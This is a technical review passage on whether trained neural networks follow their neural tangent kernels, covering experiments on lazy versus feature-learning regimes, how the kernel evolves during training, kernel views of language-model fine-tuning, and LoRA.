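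Averaging the pooled networks widened their lead over the kernel, to 85% against 77%. Random variation therefore cannot explain the lead, and neither can a large step size, because the baseline used small ones. This is the clearest evidence in the study that training selects a different function from the kernel solution and that the difference helps. For flattened convolutional networks, the result depends on the parametrization. Under the standard one, the average of networks scored 67%, the same as the kernel.

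Lee and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty for each kernel but used no explicit penalty for the baseline networks, which gave the kernels an advantage. The kernel accuracies therefore may not be those of the minimum-norm fit. For the pooled architecture, the difference seems small, since Arora and colleagues obtained about the same accuracy with a penalty of only 5 × 10⁻⁵, comparable to the rounding errors in the kernel's eigenvalues.

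Common training practices moved networks further from their kernels. Weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of a flattened convolutional network from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel's 67%. Even in wide networks, weight decay favours a different function from a ridge penalty on the kernel (see the section on regression). Fully connected networks also improved with weight decay and larger steps, to about 55%, but stayed below their kernel.

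Partially whitening the images reduces correlations between pixels and gives fine detail more weight relative to the broad patterns that dominate raw images. This preprocessing also raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within one or two points of the corresponding network. Full whitening made both less accurate. A fixed kernel depends on how strong each pattern is in the input, so part of its disadvantage on raw images probably comes from giving useful detail too little weight.

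### Changing only the output scale

These experiments compare a network with a separate model, so several things differ at once. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, instead changed the regime of a single architecture. They trained

F(x) = α (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀))

where f is a network with the 1/√m scaling, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and also the width m. Like Chizat and colleagues, they divided the loss by α². The main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers to separate clothing images into two groups, with 10,000 training images. Training stopped when every example had the correct sign and a margin above 1.

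When Geiger and colleagues plotted the test error against √m α, the curves for different widths had the same shape after rescaling. The boundary between the regimes is therefore at an α proportional to 1/√m, as the two-layer theory of Chizat and colleagues predicts. On the lazy side, the kernel changed during training by about 1/(√m α) of its initial size, and at the boundary the change was about as large as the kernel itself. For large √m α, the test error matched that of a model trained with the initial kernel held fixed.

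Widening a network at a fixed α changes its bias as well as its random variation. When Geiger and colleagues held √m α constant, the error of a single network fell with width, but the average of 20 networks had almost the same error at every width, so adding units mainly reduced the dependence on the random initialization. When α is constant, widening also moves the network towards the kernel regime, which can raise the error of the average. This explains why the average of several networks did best at an intermediate width in earlier experiments.

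The regime that gave the lower test error depended on the architecture and the data:

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST, handwritten letters, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST reduced to its 10 main directions | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |
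| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |

All the networks in the main experiments fitted their training data, so the differences in test error reflect which of the fitting functions training selected. This makes the design better suited to studying implicit bias than a comparison with a linearized network that has not finished training. But it does not test the minimum-norm formula. The loss requires only a margin above 1, not an exact output, so even a linear model could stop at many points, depending on its path. The convolutional runs also used Adam, to which the formula does not apply. Switching regimes can also affect the course of training. According to *Lazy vs hasty* (2022), linearization changes when a network learns easy and difficult examples.

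### How error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can be misleading, since the better method on 320 images may be the worse one on 1,280. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the test error falls as the number of examples n grows. They fitted the error with a curve roughly proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means that the error falls faster.

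Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the tangent-kernel model taken at the network's starting weights, and the infinite-width kernel to distinguish dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. All three used the squared loss, the same optimizer and the same step size, which was small enough for both linear models to converge. Vyas and colleagues also repeated the network runs with other step sizes. The last column gives the approximate effect of β, ignoring a small constant in the fitted curve.

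| Model | Exponent β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network, step size three times larger | 0.333 | 2.2-fold |
| Network, usual step size | 0.307 | 2.0-fold |
| Network, step size ten times smaller | 0.262 | 1.8-fold |
| Network, step size a thousand times smaller | 0.204 | 1.6-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 1.6-fold |
| Finite network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 1.5-fold |

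At ordinary step sizes, the network's advantage grows with the amount of data. The order was the same in a second task, classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, with exponents of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19. Training the dog and horse classifier to convergence instead of stopping at the best time also left the network ahead, at 0.292 against 0.219, so early stopping does not explain the difference.

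The step size accounts for much of the network's advantage over the kernels. A linear model trained with stable steps reaches the same solution whatever their size, so the network's strong dependence on step size shows that it was not following its linearization. With a step size a thousand times smaller, the network's exponent was close to those of the kernels, and Vyas and colleagues could not establish whether any advantage would remain for gradient flow on natural images. On an artificial task in which the label is the product of two hidden signs among 30 noisy inputs, they could make the steps small enough that reducing them further did not change the test error, and the network still did better than both kernels.

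Widening the network had the effect that the theory predicts only at large widths. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as the network widened, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The finite network's initial kernel improved steadily towards the same limit. A network with 1,024 channels in its first layer, 16 times the usual number, still had an exponent of 0.279. Vyas and colleagues point out that the theory applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples, while practical networks are usually much narrower than that.

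*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) also found that results depend on the width relative to the number of examples. It compared finite networks trained by noisy gradient descent with infinite-width predictions. The predictions of a fixed kernel, the one for training only the output layer, did not match the networks consistently across widths. Under the feature-learning scaling μP, finite networks stayed close to the predictions of the infinite limit. An infinite-width theory can therefore describe finite networks well if its limit preserves feature learning.

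### Why architectures give different results

Convolutional networks often do better than their kernels, while fully connected networks often do not. One reason is that weight sharing can lose its effect in the kernel limit. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a feature learned in one corner of an image is available everywhere. If the last layer is flattened, each position has independent random output weights, and the terms that connect different positions average to zero in the infinite-width kernel. The kernel is then the same as that of a network with separate filters for each position, so weight sharing does not affect the predictions.

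In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee and colleagues tested this explanation directly by shifting the test images by a few pixels. A wide flattened convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network, as if it did not share filters. A narrower network trained with weight decay, further from the kernel regime, lost accuracy much more slowly, a difference in bias that accuracy on unshifted images would not have revealed.

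Pooling makes the kernel compare every position in one image with every position in the other, so part of the benefit of weight sharing remains at infinite width. This is why pooled kernels are about ten percentage points more accurate than flattened ones. The filters still cannot adapt to the task. When filters can adapt, each one learns from every position in every image, which plausibly makes useful features easier to find than in a fully connected network. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately from other explanations.

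The data also matter. Lavie and colleagues note that feature learning helps most when the initial kernel suits the task badly. As described earlier, the kernel of a fully connected network can suit simple image datasets, because their labels depend mostly on broad patterns that already dominate the inputs. A network that adapts its features then has little to gain. The result on MNIST reversed when the dataset was reduced to ten directions, which shows that the architecture alone does not decide the outcome. Geiger and colleagues say that there is little quantitative understanding of how large the difference between the regimes should be.

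A more extreme case is the word-vector task from the previous section, on which the μP limit beat the kernel limit. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the kernel limit's accuracy at completing word analogies was close to zero because its word vectors stayed random. The task depends on the learned word vectors, so a model that fits its training data without changing them still fails.

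Some architectures may not approach the kernel regime at any useful width. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studies a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different words. "Linearized" here refers to a change in the attention formula, not to a Taylor expansion in the parameters. In these experiments, the distance from the infinite-width kernel grew with width, whereas in fully connected networks it shrinks.

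Poor results with fixed kernels have led some researchers to learn the features first and then apply a kernel method. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) does this for neural fields, networks that store an image as a function from position to colour. The infinite-width kernel cannot adapt its features to the images, so the paper uses a finite network to learn the feature map and keeps the efficient computation of kernel methods.

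## Measured tangent kernels in networks trained as in practice

Besides comparing networks with linear models, researchers have trained networks with ordinary settings and calculated the empirical NTK at intervals. The kernel changes fastest in the first few epochs, so a minimum-norm result might hold for the kernel a network reaches after them, even where it fails for the initial kernel.

### Calculating and comparing kernels

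A classifier with ten outputs has ten gradients per example, so the kernel matrix for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have 500,000 rows and take up a terabyte in single precision. Researchers therefore work with samples. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, used batches of 100 images, which give matrices with 1,000 rows. Training and test batches gave very similar spectra, which suggests that small samples are enough to estimate the spectrum. Training a linearized model does not require the matrix, because automatic differentiation can calculate ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) directly.

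Suppose two examples have labels y = (1, −1), and training changes their kernel matrix from K₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] to K = [[4, −2], [−2, 4]]. The table gives four common measures. In it, ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K.

| Measure | Formula | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | ‖K − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖ | 0 | 1.61 |
| Kernel distance | 1 − Tr(K₀K) / (‖K₀‖‖K‖) | 0 | 0.40 |
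| Alignment with the labels | yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Effective rank | e^H, with H the entropy of the eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Doubling every entry of the kernel gives a relative change of 1 but leaves the other three measures unchanged. It also leaves the minimum-norm fit K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y unchanged, because the factor of 2 cancels. The kernel distance is therefore more informative than the relative change for questions about implicit bias.

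The effective rank is roughly the number of eigenvalues that matter. It stays the same in the example because the larger eigenvalue is three times the smaller one before and after. But the larger eigenvalue first belongs to the direction (1, 1) and later to (1, −1), the direction of the labels. The alignment therefore rises, and the squared RKHS norm of the fit falls from 2 to 1/3. Baratin and colleagues subtract the average feature vector before computing the alignment. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains such measures with two clouds of points, one per class. If the class means nearly coincide, the kernel has no class structure and the alignment is low.

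### The first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and standard step sizes. They measured the kernel's speed as the kernel distance between two moments 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that interval. The speed dropped steeply within two to three epochs and then settled at a low value above zero. Standard training lowers the step size in stages, which could by itself slow the kernel down, but a run with a constant step size showed the same pattern.

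They also copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies on different random batches. The error rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights if they made the copies at the very beginning of training, but not if they made them after two or three epochs. The kernel therefore changes fastest while the order of the batches can still send training to a different region.

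In their main test, they trained the network normally for some number of epochs, linearized it at that point, and then trained only the linear model.

- Linearizing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearizing at the random start.
- Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs, out of 200, gave about the same error as training the full network to the end.

Two features of the design favor the late linearizations. Fort and colleagues stopped training each linear model when its test error was lowest. Each linear model also started from the outputs of a network that had already learned a lot, so its accuracy does not come from the new kernel alone. In a wide residual network, putting the linear model's trained weights back into the network did not improve the network's accuracy, because the linear model had moved to weights where it no longer approximated the network.

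The step size explains only part of the nonlinearity. Fort and colleagues repeated the later part of training from copies of the network, without linearizing it and with a step size a hundred times smaller. When started from copies made in the first few epochs, this training still beat the linear model, but from later copies it had no advantage. So a linear model can describe training after the early phase if the steps are small, but not the large steps of ordinary training.

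*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training examples for 800 epochs. Here too, the kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs, and its matrix looked the same from epoch 219 to the end. That is closer to a complete stop than the slow drift that Fort and colleagues saw, but ten examples show only a small part of the kernel.

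### Kernels that turn towards the labels

Baratin and colleagues trained fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and momentum. In a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, the largest and the average eigenvalue of the tangent kernel had both grown more than a hundredfold by the time training accuracy reached 100%. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, and the top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the total. The kernel also became more aligned with the labels, and in effect the network concentrated its sensitivity on a few directions related to the classes.

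Part of their evidence that this helps generalization comes from corrupted labels. When they randomized many of the training labels, the effective rank stayed low while test accuracy was rising and grew again once the network began to overfit. The kernel also aligned much better with the true labels of test images than with the partly random labels it was training on. In another experiment, they added 1,000 difficult examples, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters, to 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits than on the difficult examples. All this evidence is correlational, because nobody held the kernel's spectrum fixed to see whether test accuracy would suffer.

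The size of the effect depends on the step size and the depth of the network. With a step size of 0.003, the effective rank dropped to a level about three times as high as with 0.01. Deeper networks aligned more strongly.

Researchers have since found similar patterns outside image classification. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) studies networks that physicists fit to parton distributions, which describe how the particles inside a proton share its momentum. Six or seven leading eigenvectors of the kernel, including some that emerged only during training, were enough to reconstruct the target with small error. The kernel of a network trained on superconducting materials also concentrates in a few leading directions in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026).

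*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier measurements, that in grokking the kernel can change substantially before test accuracy improves.

### Alignment before the loss falls

If the kernel keeps changing direction while the network fits the data, the final function depends on the kernel's whole history. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified a case in which it depends only on the final kernel, Θ∞. Suppose the kernel changes direction only while the outputs are still close to zero, and afterwards only grows, so that Θₜ = g(t)Θ∞ with g increasing. The growth speeds up training without changing its path, so training ends at the minimum-norm fit for Θ∞. They call this silent alignment because the loss barely changes while the kernel is changing direction.

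They work it out for a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, whose starting weights have a small scale σ, and a target s β·x with β of length 1. The data are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The tangent kernel is

xᵀWᵀWz + ‖a‖² x·z

Early in training, the outputs are tiny, so the error nearly equals the target. The layers amplify each other, and W grows only along β. After a time of about 1/s, the kernel is proportional to x·z + (β·x)(β·z), which is twice as strong along β as in any perpendicular direction, or L times as strong with L layers. The loss starts to fall only after a time of about (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel aligns with β at a time of about 1, and the loss starts to fall at about 9.

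In this linear network, the turn does not change the result, because the direction β lies in the span of the training inputs and so the initial and final kernels have the same minimum-norm fit. A large kernel change therefore does not prove a different bias, as the anti-NTK regime of Azulay and colleagues also showed. ReLU networks are different. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones. The alignment had settled by time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

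Ordinary image data are far from white, so the network learns the dominant directions first, and the kernel keeps rotating while the loss falls in stages. In experiments with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel matched the network less closely as the data became less white, although it still predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did. Silent alignment also requires small initial weights. It shows that feature learning is compatible with a minimum-norm description, but ordinary training does not meet its conditions.

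### What the initial kernel still predicts

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested whether the initial kernel can at least rank tasks by difficulty. They kept the CIFAR-10 images and replaced the labels with the sign of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions. Like linear models, ordinary networks had lower validation accuracy on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and a ResNet-18 needed more steps and moved its weights further to fit those eigenfunctions.

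The linearized models were much more accurate than the networks, however. This is not very surprising, since the labels came from the kernel's eigenfunctions. In another set of tasks, a flat boundary separated the classes, and the researchers varied its direction. The ranking from the initial kernel was again correct, but this time the networks did better than their linearizations.

To rank tasks, they used the alignment α = Σ λⱼcⱼ², where cⱼ is the target's coefficient on the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λⱼ. They prove that the squared RKHS norm is at least ‖f‖⁴/α, so a badly aligned target always has a large norm. A well-aligned target can also have a large norm, so high alignment is a convenient indicator of an easy task but does not guarantee one. For example, a target of length 1, split equally between eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001, has an alignment of about 0.5. The bound only shows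 that its squared norm is at least 2, while the actual value is about 5,000.

They then followed the kernel during training. In a small convolutional network trained to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors captured a growing share of the label vector. When they trained the network on the 500th eigenfunction instead, the kernel's alignment with that function grew much more than its alignment with any other, so the kernel changes mostly in the direction of the training labels.

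Whether this helps depends on the task. For labels from the 400th eigenfunction, they compared a ResNet-18 with two linear models, one using the initial kernel and one using the kernel at the end of the ResNet's training. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was far lower, about the same as the ResNet's. The loss of test accuracy appeared within a few epochs. On the task with the ordinary classes, the turn greatly improved test accuracy for some networks, mostly when there were many training examples. With few examples, the weights moved less and the linearization stayed more accurate.

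The early phase of training fits the kernel to the training labels, which helps when the labels have a structure that the network can learn from the examples. The large improvement in the experiments of Fort and colleagues therefore does not hold in general.

### A kernel known only after training

Suppose training is close to linear from some time t₀ onwards, with small steps and the squared loss. The regression theorem then applies from that moment, and training ends at

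f∞(x) = f_t₀(x) + Θ_t₀(x, X) Θ_t₀(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_t₀(X))

This has the same form as the result for the kernel regime, but it explains less, because the formula accounts only for the errors that remain at t₀. Everything the network learned before then is in the offset f_t₀, which the theorem does not describe. Both the offset and the kernel depend on the training data. They also depend on the order of the batches, since the copies that Fort and colleagues separated early ended with different kernels.

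We learn little from describing a trained network as a minimum-norm fit if we may choose the kernel after training. Take any function f that fits the data exactly and define K(x, z) = f(x)f(z). The function space of this kernel contains only multiples of f, so f is its minimum-norm fit. Every exact fit, good or bad, is therefore the minimum-norm fit for some kernel. The result is informative for the initial kernel because that kernel is fixed before the labels are used.

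The explanation lacks a theory of the early phase that predicts Θ_t₀ and f_t₀ from the architecture, starting weights, data and training settings. Such predictions exist for linear networks trained on whitened data and for the special cases described earlier, such as diagonal networks and, in principle, the infinite-width limit of the maximal-update parametrization. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), existing work still describes the kernel's evolution only in controlled limits like these. Its own framework identifies a statistical preference among possible evolutions, which is weaker than predicting the kernel. The paper also reviews a result by Nyström (2026) that gradient flow alone does not eliminate the mismatch between several matrices that describe a network's learned features and tend to align during training. An explanation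 of this alignment must therefore involve something besides gradient flow.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning largely avoids the problem of the unknown kernel, because pretraining has already shaped the kernel and one can calculate it before seeing the new task. If fine-tuning stays close to linear, the regression theorem again predicts the bias, with the pretrained function as the starting point and the pretrained kernel in place of the random one.

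There is a reason to expect near-linear behaviour from a pretrained model that is already good at a task. Its initial outputs are close to the targets, and the criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues contains the distance between the two as a factor.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a theorem and tested it on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They fine-tuned it on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, using prompts to turn each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, the prompt might add "It was" and a masked word, and the classifier compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The theorem assumes that wider pretrained models answer such questions better, and perfectly in the limit of infinite width. Under this assumption, the error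 signal at the start of fine-tuning and the change in the features both go to zero as width grows.

The table compares test accuracy after fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent and after regression with the pretrained kernel, for 64 examples per label.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
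| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

By their count, the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8. For TREC, the prompt was a single colon, which tells the model almost nothing about the question it should answer. For SNLI, the prompt often produced ungrammatical sentences. Prompts mattered on the other tasks too. Without one, fine-tuning must add a new output layer, and the kernel fell up to 16 points behind the fine-tuned model on tasks where the gap with a prompt was about 3.

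Kernel behaviour here is a looser notion than the agreement between wide networks and their linearizations. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand. The linear expansion had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so a kernel that doubled would pass. They urge readers to look at the underlying numbers as well, which are mostly close for the sentiment tasks.

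Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which early in training approximately follows the sign of each gradient component. The kernel for that rule is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(z)). It is not symmetric, so the usual theory of RKHS norms does not apply directly. A symmetric version takes the sign of both gradients. In tests, both kernels did about as well as the ordinary kernel on most tasks.

### When fine-tuning leaves the linear regime

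Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that ordinary fine-tuning is not always linear and propose to make it so by adding the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖². Plenk and colleagues used the same device for cross-entropy, but here θ₀ are the pretrained weights. The weights then never move further than 2RC/λ from θ₀, where R is the length of the initial error vector and C bounds how fast the outputs can change with the weights. If the network is smooth within a radius r of θ₀, λ ≥ 2RC/r keeps the weights within that radius throughout training.

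Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give a weaker bound on the gap between the network and its linear model. The bound grows in proportion to training time, and part of it remains however large λ is, so it does not show that a strongly penalized model ends at the kernel solution. The argument of Plenk and colleagues does show this for wide networks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that too strong a penalty harms the fine-tuned model. They report that when linearization is a good description, the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel correlate strongly with how well low-rank fine-tuning works, so one can estimate the outcome before training.

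Measurements on larger models support the same conclusion. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports the error of the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on two tasks. The error ranged from about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews to less than 0.001 for CodeLlama-34B on both tasks. This error grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so these values hold for the amount of fine-tuning tested, not for arbitrarily long runs.

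Transformers trained from random weights behave differently. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* extends its argument to attention with trainable weights under standard initialization. It also finds that adversarial changes to the training data alter how much the model depends on individual examples two to nine times as much as in ReLU networks. The linear behaviour in fine-tuning therefore comes from the pretrained starting point, not from the transformer's width.

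### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W, adds to it a product BA of two smaller matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the model is initially the same as the pretrained one.

LoRA adds a low-rank product BA to the weight matrix W. When B is zero, only B has a nonzero gradient, which is GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix W. The LoRA kernel is thus the full kernel computed from randomly projected gradients, and random projections approximately preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues prove that the two kernels nearly agree at a sufficiently high rank. If full fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, LoRA does too, and both have nearly the same minimum-norm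 solution.

The condition on the rank matters because the projection can distort the size of G. If G involves only one input direction, the projection multiplies its squared length by a random factor that varies by about √(2/r) for rank r, which is 50% for rank 8 and 12.5% for rank 128. The errors of different layers partly cancel because each layer has its own random A.

LoRA also adds a nonlinearity that full fine-tuning lacks. If B changes by ΔB and A by ΔA, the weight matrix W changes by ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA, where the last term is a product of two trained quantities. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) separates the same kinds of terms at each training step, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) drops the product to obtain a linear problem. In the measurements of *Stable-LoRA* (2026), B grew quickly from near zero while the length of A stayed steady,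 so most of each update came from the linear term. But A can change direction without changing length, and the rest of the network remains nonlinear in W.

Outside the kernel regime, full fine-tuning and LoRA have different biases. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) models full fine-tuning as a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of the weight change, and LoRA as a penalty on the sum of its singular values, with a limit on the rank. The second penalty comes from weight decay on the factors, because ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is at least the sum of the singular values of BA for every factorization. This is the matrix version of the inequality for a single ReLU unit. LoRA with weight decay therefore favours changes that use few directions, whereas the kernel solution spreads the change over all directions that help. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) analyses matrix factorization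 from a small initialization and finds that training first aligns the factors with the required change and then fits it, much like silent alignment.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, argue that realistic LoRA training happens outside the kernel regime. They distinguish a special regime, containing the idealized setups where linearization works, from a generic regime where it does not. In the generic regime, they prove that training reaches either a global minimizer of low rank and small size or a clearly different solution of high rank and large size. They attribute LoRA's tendency to reach the first kind to an implicit bias, in which starting B at zero and applying weight decay keep training in the region of small, low-rank changes.
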